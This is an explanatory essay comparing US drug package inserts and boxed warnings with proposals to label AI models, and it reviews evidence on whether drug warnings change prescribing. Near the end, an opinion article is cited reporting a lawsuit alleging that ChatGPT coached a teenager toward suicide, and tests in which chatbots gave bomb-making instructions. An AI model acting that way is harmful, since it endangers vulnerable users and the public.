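# Drug package inserts and boxed warnings as a model for AI model cards

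## How drug labels and boxed warnings work

A model card is a structured document in which the developer of an AI model describes the model's purpose, test results and limitations. Prescription drugs in the United States have long come with a similar document, but a government agency must approve its text before the company may sell the drug. This approval requirement is a large part of why several researchers and commentators want AI documentation to look more like a drug label.

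The package insert, also known as the prescribing information, is legally part of a drug's "labeling", which also includes the carton, the container and any text for patients. Labeling is the main way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells professionals and patients about a drug, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*. The insert is for doctors, pharmacists and nurses. The FDA (2006) explained when it redesigned the format that the law allows prescription drugs only under a licensed practitioner's supervision, so the agency intends the insert for the practitioner.

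### From a single box to a federal format

American law at first required very little of drug labels. Before 1906, sellers of acetanilide, a painkiller with a record of poisonings, did not even have to name the active ingredient, according to the FDA's *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.* For Findlay, the next big step was the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required directions for use and warnings about unsafe doses.

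Boxed warnings began with the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which went on sale in 1949. By the early 1950s, doctors knew that it could cause fatal aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in as many as 1 in 20,000 patients. The FDA changed the label, but doctors kept prescribing the drug for infections that did not require it. In 1961 the agency ordered a boxed warning, which it counts as the first. The warning was meant only for prescribers. In *Dissemination of Risk Information*, a course for pharmacists at the University of Connecticut, Gianutsos (2026) notes that it appeared in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, the annual volume in which doctors looked up labels, and that nobody passed it on to patients directly.

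A year later, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress amended the 1938 act to require companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. As a result, a modern indication is a use for which the company has produced evidence that satisfied the FDA.

Warnings to patients have a separate history, and accounts differ on when it began. In 1968, inhalers containing isoproterenol, an asthma drug, began to carry a short notice against overuse, because too many puffs could narrow the airways instead of opening them. This was the first prescription drug warning addressed to patients. Oral contraceptives followed in 1970, with a text on uses, risks and precautions. The FDA's history lists the pill as the second product with a patient insert, while Gianutsos dates the patient insert from the pill. Both are defensible, since the inhaler notice only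 addressed misuse, whereas the pill's text was meant to help healthy women decide whether to take the drug. According to the pharmacy-law text on Skyscape, the reason for the pill rule was that many women took the drug and few knew it could cause blood clots.

When the FDA extended patient inserts to estrogen drugs in 1977, after studies linked estrogen to cancer of the womb lining, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association and others sued. They argued that the FDA had no power to require the inserts and that the leaflet came between doctor and patient. A federal court in Delaware rejected both arguments in 1980. The judge wrote that the manufacturers really wanted "a right to control patient access to information". He held that the FDA may require disclosure of side effects serious enough to bear on a patient's decision, and that labeling that omitted them would be misleading. Doctors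 remained free to tell patients they disagreed with the leaflet.

The FDA won the case, but its program for patient inserts was canceled in 1981. The agency had planned a pilot covering 50 to 75 classes of drugs, followed by inserts for nearly all prescription drugs. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, blames the cancellation on drug companies, trade groups of pharmacists and physicians, and Congress in its *Comments on the Proposed Revision to Prescription Drug Label Format* (2001). Private leaflets replaced the program, and the FDA found that their usefulness varied widely, according to RAPS's *Essentials of Healthcare Product Labeling*, a handbook from a society of regulatory professionals. In the late 1990s the agency adopted a narrower program. Under its *Prescription Drug Product Labeling; Medication Guide Requirements*, pharmacies hand out an approved leaflet, the Medication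 Guide, with selected drugs that pose a serious public health concern. As a result, many prescription drugs have no approved text for patients, though all have an insert for professionals. A 2023 FDA proposal would create a new type of patient labeling with the essential facts about a drug.

A 1979 rule set the content and order of eleven required sections in the insert for doctors, starting with the drug's chemical description. Earlier regulations had listed section headings but mostly hadn't specified what belonged under them. The 1979 rule also put the boxed warning into regulation, for problems that may lead to death or serious injury. This is why some writers date the boxed warning to 1979, although chloramphenicol had one in 1961.

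### The insert since 2006

By the 1990s the inserts had grown so long that doctors struggled to find anything in them. Public Citizen complained of "a sea of black ink". The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (2000), the proposal that led to the present format, gives several reasons for the growth. Drugs had become more complicated, and there was more to report about interactions and particular groups of patients. Doctors also needed extra information about drugs that had reached the market through accelerated approval. And companies had begun listing virtually every adverse event they knew of, plausible or not, to protect themselves in lawsuits.

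The FDA then surveyed office-based physicians by telephone in 1993 and 1994, and found that they mostly opened the insert with a specific question in mind, after tentatively choosing a drug. They valued the dosage section near the end of the insert but seldom read the clinical pharmacology section near the front. In a separate survey about vaccine inserts, 71 percent of physicians expected to use the inserts more if they had a summary, and 80 percent wanted that summary to be no longer than half a page. The FDA went through four prototypes before it proposed a rule.

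Under the 2006 final rule, an insert opens with Highlights, a summary of at most half a page, not counting any boxed warning. It gives the year of first US approval, recent major changes with their dates, the main points on use, dose and risk, and a telephone number for reporting suspected adverse reactions. A contents list follows, and then the full prescribing information, which begins with the boxed warning, if the drug has one, and continues with up to seventeen numbered sections. Their order is fixed, with indications in section 1, dosage in section 2, contraindications (situations in which the drug must not be used) in section 4, warnings and precautions in section 5, adverse reactions in section 6 and clinical studies in section 14.

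The standard of evidence varies by section, and a company needs stronger evidence to claim a benefit than the FDA needs to require a warning. To list an indication, a company ordinarily needs substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, and it may not suggest other uses elsewhere in the label. A contraindication must rest on a known hazard, and if there are no contraindications, the section must read "None". A warning requires only reasonable evidence of a causal link, even if the link is unproven. In the adverse reactions section, the company must list reactions seen in trials, with the placebo rate beside them where possible, separately from those reported after the drug went on sale.

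The insert must also disclose gaps in the evidence. If nobody has shown that a drug is safe and effective in children, the insert must ordinarily include the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." The FDA acknowledges, however, that the insert may leave out known information, such as the details of some clinical trials. The redesign covered only drugs approved from mid-2001 onward and older ones whose makers applied to add a new use. The earlier order of sections still applied to all other drugs in June 2026, according to *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug* in the eCFR, the government's continually updated online text of its regulations.

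### One boxed warning, from first reports to removal

The FDA approved varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, in 2006. Soon afterwards, news stories, websites, case reports and entries in the FDA's adverse-event database described patients who had become suicidal, aggressive or erratic. Collecting such reports after a product goes on sale is called post-market surveillance. Drugs need it because trials before approval are often too small and too short to reveal rare harms. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) tracked 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999 and found that 56 later gained a new boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons. After adjusting for the short time some drugs had been on sale, it estimated that a new drug had a 20 percent chance of either outcome over 25 years. Half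 of the changes came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

Reports alone do not show that a drug caused the harm. The FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guidance document without binding force, lists what reviewers can weigh. They can look at how often reports come in, whether the event is more common on the drug than on placebo, whether higher doses bring more of it, and whether it stops when patients stop the drug and returns when they restart. If the evidence is reasonable, the harm goes into section 5 of the insert. A box takes something more, and the guidance names three situations that ordinarily justify one:

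1. The reaction is so serious in proportion to the drug's benefit that a prescriber must weigh it before using the drug at all.
2. The reaction is serious, but doctors can prevent it or soften it, for instance by choosing patients carefully or monitoring them.
3. The FDA has approved the drug only with restrictions on its distribution or use.

Suicidal behavior in people taking varenicline to quit smoking fits the first description, and arguably the second, since a doctor can watch for changes in mood. The FDA issued a public health advisory on the drug in 2008 and required a boxed warning in 2009.

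The FDA has no numerical threshold, such as a death rate, for requiring a boxed warning. Gianutsos describes the decision as a regulatory judgment that draws on trials, later reports, plausible mechanisms and expert opinion. The FDA can require a box for a harm that nobody has observed with a drug if related drugs cause it. This discretion leads to some inconsistency. Lasser and colleagues found that three beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, received the same boxed warning about stopping treatment abruptly, in 1983, 1985 and 1987, while three others in the class had no such box.

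The FDA and the manufacturer negotiate the wording of a boxed warning. The FDA's drug center usually consults an advisory committee first and usually follows its advice, though it doesn't have to. The manufacturer often writes the draft. The two sides then have 30 days to discuss the draft and suggest changes, and the FDA may ask for edits or further studies, or press for a narrower indication. The company has reason to resist because a box may reduce its sales. If the two sides cannot agree, the FDA decides. A company also cannot add a box without the FDA's approval. The finished box has a heading in capitals that includes the word "WARNING", a brief account of the risk, and the number of the section with the details. The version in Highlights is limited to 20 lines.

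The FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning in 2016, after seven years, when a large clinical trial in patients with and without psychiatric illness found no increase in clinically significant psychiatric events. In November 2025, without a new trial, the agency lifted most of the boxed warning that hormone therapy for menopause had carried since 2003. It kept the warning about endometrial cancer on systemic estrogen-only products. The agency argued that the women in the original study, who were 63 on average, had been too old to represent typical users, and that their hormone formulation was no longer common. Gianutsos cites an epidemiologist who observed that the FDA had reassessed the balance of risk and benefit without new information.

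Sometimes even a boxed warning is not enough. Isotretinoin, an acne drug approved in 1982, causes birth defects, and its insert warned against use in pregnancy from the start. Letters also went to 500,000 prescribers and 60,000 pharmacists. The number of affected babies was still alarming by 1987, and in 1988 the manufacturer added a boxed warning, consent forms and a pregnancy prevention program. In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress gave the FDA general authority to require such measures through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). Under a REMS, the FDA can limit prescribing to doctors with special training or certification, limit dispensing to certified pharmacies, or require patients to have a laboratory test or enroll in a registry to get the drug. It can also lift these requirements, as it did in 2025 for the antipsychotic clozapine.

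### What gives the label force, and where that force ends

The FDA's strongest power is deciding whether to approve a drug. Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013) divides the agency's work into review before sale and oversight after it, and the insert matters in both. A company submits a draft insert with supporting data. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and labeling specialists at the FDA review the draft, ask for more data and send back edits, usually over several rounds. If the company and the FDA cannot agree on the text, the FDA does not approve the drug.

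After approval, the company must update the insert if new evidence makes it false or misleading. Federal law treats a drug with false or misleading labeling as "misbranded", and selling a misbranded drug is illegal. The FDA can ask for a change by letter, and since the 2007 act it has been able to require one when it learns of a new serious risk.

Patients can also sue. In most states a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knows or should know about, and for prescription drugs it generally meets that duty by warning the doctor adequately. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, found the 1982 warning on isotretinoin sufficient to protect the manufacturer. In the preamble to the 2006 rule, the FDA argued that its approval of a label should block many such suits. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the case of a musician who lost an arm to gangrene after an injection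 of a nausea drug. The approved label had mentioned the danger, but a jury thought the warning too weak. The Court held that the manufacturer is responsible for the label at all times, and noted that a company may strengthen an ordinary warning without waiting for the FDA. Makers of generic drugs can't do this because they must copy the brand-name label, and in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court shielded them from state failure-to-warn claims for that reason.

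All of this binds the company but generally not the doctor, who may lawfully prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a use, dose or patient group that the label does not cover. Droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, received a boxed warning about heart rhythm in 2001, and critics objected that most of the fatal cases involved doses far above those used for nausea. The FDA answered that the box applied to the doses in the insert, which started at 2.5 milligrams, that the agency had no data to judge lower doses, and that it does not regulate off-label use within a clinician's professional judgment.

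The FDA can require a label to warn about an unapproved use if that use is common and carries a significant risk. Antipsychotics, for example, have a boxed warning about higher mortality in elderly patients with dementia-related psychosis, a condition most of these drugs are not approved to treat. Doctors may still prescribe them for it. A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) can limit who may prescribe or receive a drug, but few drugs have one. For the rest, the main check on off-label prescribing is malpractice suits, in which lawyers can use the package insert as evidence.

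## Who proposes labeling AI like drugs, and what they would copy

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the model card, names several precedents for it, but the drug package insert isn't one of them. The paper compares the card to TRIPOD, a set of reporting guidelines for medical prediction models, and to the datasheets that electronics makers publish about their components. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the card's section on unsuitable uses. The precedent from drug regulation is a 1998 FDA requirement that companies break down clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender.

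That requirement resembles what Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wanted from AI developers. Commercial face recognition systems were already in use when researchers found that they made more errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers test a model on each group separately and publish every result. Their paper includes a sample card for a smile detector. When the detector classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, a difference that an overall error rate would have hidden.

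Some of the card's nine sections have counterparts in an insert. Intended uses are a little like indications, and out-of-scope uses are a little like contraindications. For example, a second sample card, for a program that scores how toxic online comments are, rules out fully automated moderation. But the developer decides how broad the intended use is, and nobody has to approve that decision. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested outside audits as a supplement.

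### Labels for hospital AI

The drug comparison came from medicine, where Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) introduced a one-page label for clinicians at Duke University in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. The idea grew out of a question about a model that predicted, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in the hospital. The team had agreed to use the model to start palliative care early and discuss what treatment patients wanted. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

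The danger wasn't obvious at first, but the team thought of an earlier model, described by Microsoft researchers, that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to allocate care might have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive. Using the Duke model for intensive care would have been equivalent to off-label prescribing, and clinicians had no document setting out the limits of its proper use.

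The "Model Facts" label gives the model's name, version and location, a summary, an explanation of how it calculates risk, test results, uses and directions, warnings, and links to further information. Sendak and colleagues modeled this structure on product information for food, drugs and devices. Their example is a label for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its warnings tell clinicians not to use the model:

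- in settings where nobody has evaluated it
- after a patient's first episode of sepsis has begun
- in intensive care without further evaluation
- to assign treatment automatically

A package insert is the same across the country, but each hospital that adopts a model needs a new Model Facts label with results from its own patients. Sendak and colleagues want a hospital body, similar to the pharmacy and therapeutics committee that monitors medications and their adverse outcomes, to approve both the model and its label. Such a body may know the hospital's patients better than a federal agency does, but it can only keep a product out of its own hospital, while the FDA can keep one off the market.

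A hospital may also start using a model before anyone has tested it elsewhere, and fill in the label's section on outside testing later. Sendak and colleagues said that the label's design still needed rigorous testing and that they did not want hospitals to adopt it immediately. They also hadn't decided where clinicians should see the label, or how to inform someone who receives a text alert without knowing that a model produced it.

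Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required vendors of electronic health records to disclose 31 facts about the AI products they distribute. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* adds fields for them to the original label, and anyone may reuse the template for free.

Writing in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024, Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT proposed a "responsible use" label that copies the package insert more closely. *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* lists the label's eight components, most of which have a direct counterpart in the insert.

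| Component of the responsible use label | Nearest section of a package insert |
|---|---|
| Approved usage | Indications and usage (1) |
| Unapproved usage | None |
| Warnings and precautions | Warnings and precautions (5) |
| Potential side effects | Adverse reactions (6) |
| Adverse reactions | Adverse reactions (6) |
| Use in specific populations | Use in specific populations (8) |
| Ingredients | Description (11) |
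| Completed studies | Clinical studies (14) |

The list omits contraindications and the boxed warning but has a heading for unapproved uses, which the insert lacks. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Ghassemi said a label should make clear the "time, place, and manner" of a model's intended use. Time matters because medical practice changes, so a user should know, for instance, whether the training data include the Covid-19 pandemic. Place matters because models tend to perform worse in new locations.

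For generative models, which can do many different tasks, Ghassemi thinks how a model is used matters more. Suppose a developer has tested a model that reads a patient's notes and suggests billing codes. The developer can disclose that it tends to overbill for certain conditions. Someone could also use the same model to decide who sees a specialist, but nobody has tested it for that, so the label should list this as an unapproved use.

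In this example, however, "approved" means little more than that the developer has tested the model for the task. Ghassemi wants developers and deploying organizations to write the first version of the label. Someone should then check their claims before deployment, and Ghassemi suggests that agencies of the US Department of Health and Human Services could be involved. In the interview, Ghassemi doesn't specify which agency would check the claims or what evidence would be enough. *Striking a Balance*, a proposal for labels on digital health tools, comes closer to the FDA's rule for indications because it would tie the claims a company may make to the type of evidence behind them.

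Ghassemi also expects labels to improve the models themselves. If developers know they will have to disclose that they trained a model only on conversations with male chatbot users, they may collect better data. This is plausible, but it depends on someone noticing when a developer leaves out an embarrassing fact.

Nsoesie and Ghassemi also hope that when people use a model in ways its label doesn't cover, the label "forces them to take responsibility". A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label takes on that responsibility. *The Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that blame is harder to assign with AI. It could fall on the designer, the technician who entered the data, or the clinician who had to weigh the software's answer against other evidence. A label would help assign blame most when a clinician ignored an explicit limit, and much less when the model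 failed at an approved task.

The eight components don't include a system for collecting reports of harm. Ghassemi points out that drugs have such a system and that AI models often aren't monitored this way. A label can't fill this gap alone, because without reports like those that led to varenicline's boxed warning, nobody would know what new warnings to add. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes copying this part of drug regulation too, including the power to recall or withdraw a product.

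### Labels for patients and the public

Clinicians are the main readers of the Duke label, but Zhu, Cukier and Richardson (2024), in *Nutrition Facts, Drug Facts, and Model Facts*, wrote a template for the general public. They work on gun violence, where many people distrust predictive models because of failures in policing. They took the layout of the Nutrition Facts panel on food and added the uses and warnings from Drug Facts, the panel that shoppers read on over-the-counter medicines, rather than from the package insert for doctors.

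Their template fits on one page and has four parts. The first describes the model's purpose in a sentence. The second gives its accuracy, including how much it improves on a simpler method. The third shows how well it works for people of different races, genders and ages. The fourth lists warnings in plain language, for example that a model built on data about urban gun violence may not work in rural areas.

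Zhu and colleagues tried the template on a tool that police used to identify people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Its makers had tested it on 237,232 people with past police contact. The published paper gave one strong accuracy score, but not the one that Zhu and colleagues consider standard when very few people are in the group a model is meant to identify. It also gave no results by race, gender or age, so that part of the label stayed empty. On the label, they warned that the tool's use of criminal histories might reproduce biases in policing.

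The blank spaces may be the most useful part of this label, much like the statement in a drug insert that safety in children has not been established. But developers would fill in the template themselves, and Zhu and colleagues do not propose a reviewer. They also say researchers still need to test whether people understand the label.

*Building Trust* (2026), a study in the *American Journal of Managed Care*, asked the public what it wanted to know. In 2024 the researchers held five online meetings with a total of 159 people from across Michigan. Participants received a booklet beforehand, then spent five and a half hours listening to presentations and talking in small groups. Afterwards each person had 21 votes to divide among ten kinds of information about an AI tool used in health care. These came out on top:

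| What participants wanted to know | Votes |
|---|---|
| How the tool protects their privacy | 500 |
| Whether it works for all patients, regardless of gender, race, ethnicity, age or disability | 439 |
| Whether it meets industry standards for safety and effectiveness | 432 |
| How it is used in their care | 422 |
| Whether it improves health | 410 |

Privacy was clearly the favorite, since an even split would have given each item about 334 votes if everyone had used all of theirs. Drug inserts have no privacy section because drugs don't collect data. Participants also suggested adding who funded the tool, whether it affected their costs, and who was liable for mistakes. Ninety-four percent thought it fairly or very true that health systems should tell patients when they use AI.

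The researchers deliberately recruited many people from underrepresented communities, so the sample does not represent Michigan as a whole. They also chose the ten items in advance, and their educational materials may have influenced the votes. Many participants gave safety and effectiveness less weight because they assumed that someone had already evaluated the tool thoroughly. That assumption is a problem for any label not backed by a regulator, and *Building Trust* warns that it is not always true.

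In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 33 participants (78.6 percent) said that labels would be necessary for AI tools in their care, but some worried that labels would confuse people or oversimplify the technology. Labels can also make patients more willing to accept AI, which is a benefit only if the AI deserves their trust. According to *From assistance to autonomy*, research presented at an FDA-related webcast in January 2026 found that information such as regulatory approval, performance and oversight by clinicians raised trust in AI heart devices by 14 to 19 percent.

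### Chatbots and frontier models

Most of these labels are designed for models with a limited set of medical or research tasks. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the policy research group AI Now Institute, covers AI more broadly and focuses on the agency behind the drug label. It argues that drugs were once about as opaque as AI is now, and that companies began to study them properly because they needed evidence before they could sell them. The FDA also publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. If AI Now is right, a label can only be as informative as the studies developers are forced to do.

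AI Now wants those studies to cover benefits as well as risks. AI companies often rely on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red teaming can reveal dangers but, unlike the trials behind a drug's indication, can't show that the product works.

AI Now is more doubtful about general-purpose models. Regulators can test a finished product for a particular use, but they can't list every use of a model that thousands of companies may build on. Developers of these models also rarely make claims specific enough to test. AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation for ideas. It still wants developers to document the models and their training data so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

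It also points out that the organization that buys an AI system often uses it on someone else, such as a job applicant. A label may help an employer choose a system, but better wording wouldn't help an applicant who may never see the label and often can't opt out of the system. Doctors have a duty to act in their patients' interest, but employers have no similar duty to applicants.

Proposals for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, tend to copy the FDA's power to approve products rather than its drug labels. AI Now quotes several of these proposals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models, with tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits. Markus Anderljung and coauthors suggested requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and cited drug manufacturing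 as an industry that already works this way. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose an "FDA for algorithms", warn that requiring approval before release would cause technological stagnation.

*AI needs a warning label before it's too late*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues for an AI equivalent of the boxed warning. It calls on Congress to require visible warnings on every AI product about confident falsehoods, scams, deepfakes and help with harmful requests. The article cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT coached a teenager into suicide, and tests in which chatbots gave instructions for making bombs. It argues that the small notice under ChatGPT's text box, which tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, is too weak. It also calls for chief executives to face the courts if they release unsafe systems.

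This proposal has little in common with a drug's boxed warning. The article claims that families see the box before anyone swallows a pill, but the box is in the insert written for prescribers. Each box also concerns a particular drug or class of drugs, and the FDA can remove it. A warning that listed the same dangers on every AI product would be more like the one on a pack of cigarettes. It would not help anyone choose between two chatbots, and the article doesn't say who would decide when a product no longer needed it.

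### The case for food labels

In *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, law professor Sara Gerke (2023) prefers nutrition labels to prescription drug labels as a model for medical AI because people already know the format and can take it in quickly. Gerke notes that a few scholars have suggested drug labels, but that most favor nutrition labels. To show why labeling matters, Gerke imagines a Black patient whose dermatologist uses an AI tool to check for skin cancer. The tool misses an early melanoma because its developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, and its labeling doesn't disclose this.

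Gerke's label still resembles a drug insert in content. It has eleven kinds of information, including indications for use, test results, and warnings (such as contraindications). It also covers the training data, privacy and security, and alternatives to the device. The label should fit on one page, with further information in separate instructions. For models that continue to learn after release, manufacturers would have to keep the label up to date and notify users of changes.

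Gerke wants the FDA to set the standards, either in binding regulations or in guidance, which it could revise more easily. The agency could also make manufacturers show that people can use a device correctly after reading only its label, as it did with Apple's heart-rhythm app. Gerke answers the objection that nobody reads labels by saying that people should at least have the choice. But a label must not become an excuse for selling a bad product, and Gerke argues that the FDA should never have authorized a tool like the one in the melanoma example. In *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices*, Gerke (2025) adds a simpler label, modeled on front-of-package food labels, for people who want the main points at a glance.

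Modeling AI labels on food labels instead of drug labels changes who they are for. A drug insert, which can run to many pages, helps a trained professional decide whether a product suits a particular patient, while a nutrition label lets shoppers compare products in seconds. Shoppers can do this because every manufacturer reports the same quantities, such as calories and grams of sugar, in the same way. AI has few standard measures like these. Accuracy figures from two hospitals may not be comparable if their patients differ, which is why Sendak and colleagues wanted a new label for each site.

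Officials have used the food comparison more loosely. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Medical AI Tools Can Make Dangerous Mistakes*, the federal health technology office's "nutrition label" proposal for medical AI specified what information developers should disclose but not how the label should look, so it lacked the familiar format that Gerke values most.

The choice also affects who checks the label. The FDA approves package inserts in advance, but not nutrition labels. Gerke's proposal largely avoids this weakness because many medical AI devices already need FDA authorization. General-purpose chatbots do not need it, so a food-style label on one could reach the public without any regulator having read it.

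## Do drug labels change what doctors and patients do?

Proposals to label AI like drugs assume that people will act on the labels. Researchers have tested this assumption for drugs, and a warning can fail in four ways. Doctors and patients may not notice it, may notice it but keep prescribing or taking the drug as before, or may skip a specific instruction, such as a blood test before treatment. Even if they do respond, patients may end up no healthier.

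Most studies measure only prescribing, because it is easy to count from insurance and pharmacy records. But a drop in prescriptions does not always mean a warning worked as intended. If a warning is meant to get doctors to watch patients more closely and they stop prescribing the drug instead, some patients lose a treatment that was helping them.

### Measuring the effect of a warning

The simplest method is to compare prescribing before and after a warning, but this misleads if prescribing was already changing. In Canada, use of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone fell substantially between May and October 2007, before the government's warning in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not establish whether the warning had any further effect. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole decline to the warning. The comparison can also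 miss a real effect. Use of newer antipsychotics in the US was growing by 34 percent a year before their 2005 boxed warning, according to Gianutsos, so even level sales afterwards would have been a big change.

An interrupted time series takes the earlier trend into account. Researchers collect many measurements, usually monthly, fit a line to the months before the warning, and extend it to estimate what would have happened without the warning. Then they look for a jump or drop at the time of the warning and a change in slope afterwards. Another event in the same month can still distort the result, so the better studies add a comparison group that the warning did not affect.

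A study's method seems to strongly affect whether it finds that a drug warning worked. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice* (Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 articles on drug warnings. The warning had its intended effect in 72 percent of the before-and-after analyses but in only 41 percent of the interrupted time series. Another 41 percent of the time series had mixed results. The two groups of studies covered different drugs, so method may not explain the whole gap.

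*Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) examined 24 safety advisories from the US, Canada, Britain and Denmark, comparing most of them with a country that had not issued the same advisory at the time. The study excluded drugs used mainly in hospitals. Drug use fell by an average of 5.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 1 to 11 percent) after the 20 advisories that did not concern dosage, and showed no clear change after the four that did. The advisories were letters to doctors and alerts on regulators' websites, so boxed warnings may have a larger effect.

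### Which instructions doctors follow

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011), the broadest American review, covers 49 studies of FDA warnings on 16 drugs or drug classes. A third of the studies are about antidepressants, and about half involve a boxed warning. The review groups the results by what the FDA had asked for. The examples come from UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), an account of the review from the year it appeared in a journal.

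| What the warning asked for | What usually happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General caution about a serious risk | Anything from a large drop in use to no change | Patients moved from rosiglitazone to other diabetes drugs after an alert about heart risks |
| Avoiding the drug in some patients | Use fell, including among patients the warning did not cover | Adults took fewer antidepressants after warnings about children |
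| Not combining it with certain other drugs | A slow decline, often after repeated warnings | Alerts about the stomach drug cisapride began in 1995, but combined use fell sharply only after the third, in 1998 |
| More tests or monitoring | No large or lasting increase | Glucose testing did not change among patients on antipsychotics |

Warnings affected new patients more than those already taking a drug. Use fell faster when doctors had an alternative, and messages worked better when they were specific or repeated. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, a Scottish time series, also points to clear instructions as a reason a 2004 warning had more effect than one in 2009. However, Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between advisories with and without prescribing advice, though 20 advisories is a small sample for this comparison.

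Dusetzina also reports that doctors and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. Doctors are more likely to know that a warning exists. Gianutsos describes a survey sent to 2,400 Canadian pediatricians after a warning about antidepressants. About three-quarters of prescribers had heard of the warning. Most of those had changed their prescribing in some way, but only about a third followed their patients more closely.

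*FDA drug prescribing warnings* (Wagner, Chan and colleagues, 2006) is the largest study of whether doctors obey boxed warnings. It used insurance claims from 929,958 members of ten US health plans between 1999 and mid-2001. More than 40 percent of the members received at least one drug with a boxed warning that could apply to them. For some of these drugs, the researchers checked whether doctors had done what the warning required.

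Their best-known result is that the rate of noncompliance ranged from 0.3 to 49.6 percent, depending on the warning. The study's abstract and Harvard Gazette's *Warning labels on high-risk drugs inconsistently heeded by doctors* (2005) both report the range this way. In the abstract, 49.6 percent is the share of new treatments that began without a required laboratory test. Gianutsos mistakenly gives the range as the rate of compliance, which would mean that doctors disobeyed even the best-followed warning more than half the time.

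Doctors rarely prescribed drugs to pregnant women when the boxed warning ruled this out completely. They followed warnings that called for tests much less often. *Physician compliance with medication black box warnings is mixed*, a summary from the federal agency that supported the study, reports 74,666 new treatments that called for a baseline test. Among patients who continued on a drug that required regular tests, 13 percent missed them. For four drugs that patients should not combine with certain others, 9 percent of prescriptions came on the same day as one of those others.

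One explanation is that avoiding a drug takes a single decision, while testing adds work for the doctor and the patient. Wagner and colleagues also suggested that some doctors doubted the value of the tests. Those doctors may sometimes have been right. A 2006 study by Lasser and others found that less than 1 percent of the prescriptions that violated a boxed warning led to harm, and it found far fewer violations than earlier research had (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Study finds <1% of prescriptions that violate black box warnings*). Lasser's team wanted the FDA to word warnings precisely enough for electronic health records to check them automatically.

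### Montelukast

Montelukast, an asthma and allergy pill approved in 1998, has carried first an ordinary warning and then a boxed one for roughly the same harm. Reports of depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts led the FDA to issue safety alerts in 2008 and 2009, and the insert has included a warning about mental health since 2008. When the FDA announced a boxed warning in March 2020, it said many health professionals and patients were still unaware of the risk, according to AJMC's *FDA steps up warning for montelukast*. The agency now advised doctors to avoid the drug for mild symptoms, and pharmacies were to give patients a Medication Guide.

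*Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022 to track use of the drug before and after the boxed warning. For each month, the researchers assembled a group of asthma patients. The abstract gives the largest group as 614,637 people, although the paper also lists 747,829 for October 2020. Before the warning, 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not on montelukast started it each month. After the warning, that number immediately fell by 1.7, or nearly 30 percent, and stayed down.

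Patients already on montelukast mostly kept taking it after the boxed warning. The number of asthma patients using it fell gradually, from about 160 per 1,000 before the warning to about 152 by the end of 2022, a drop of roughly 5 percent. Some of these patients and their doctors may never have heard about the warning. But continuing was often reasonable, because someone who has taken a drug for years without psychiatric symptoms has better evidence about their own risk than a new patient does. Many had also tried other treatments first.

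The warning came in the same month as the Covid-19 pandemic, which could also have caused the fall in montelukast use. Shanmugam and colleagues therefore looked at other non-inhaled asthma drugs that had no new warning. Use of those drugs kept rising, so the pandemic probably does not explain the fall.

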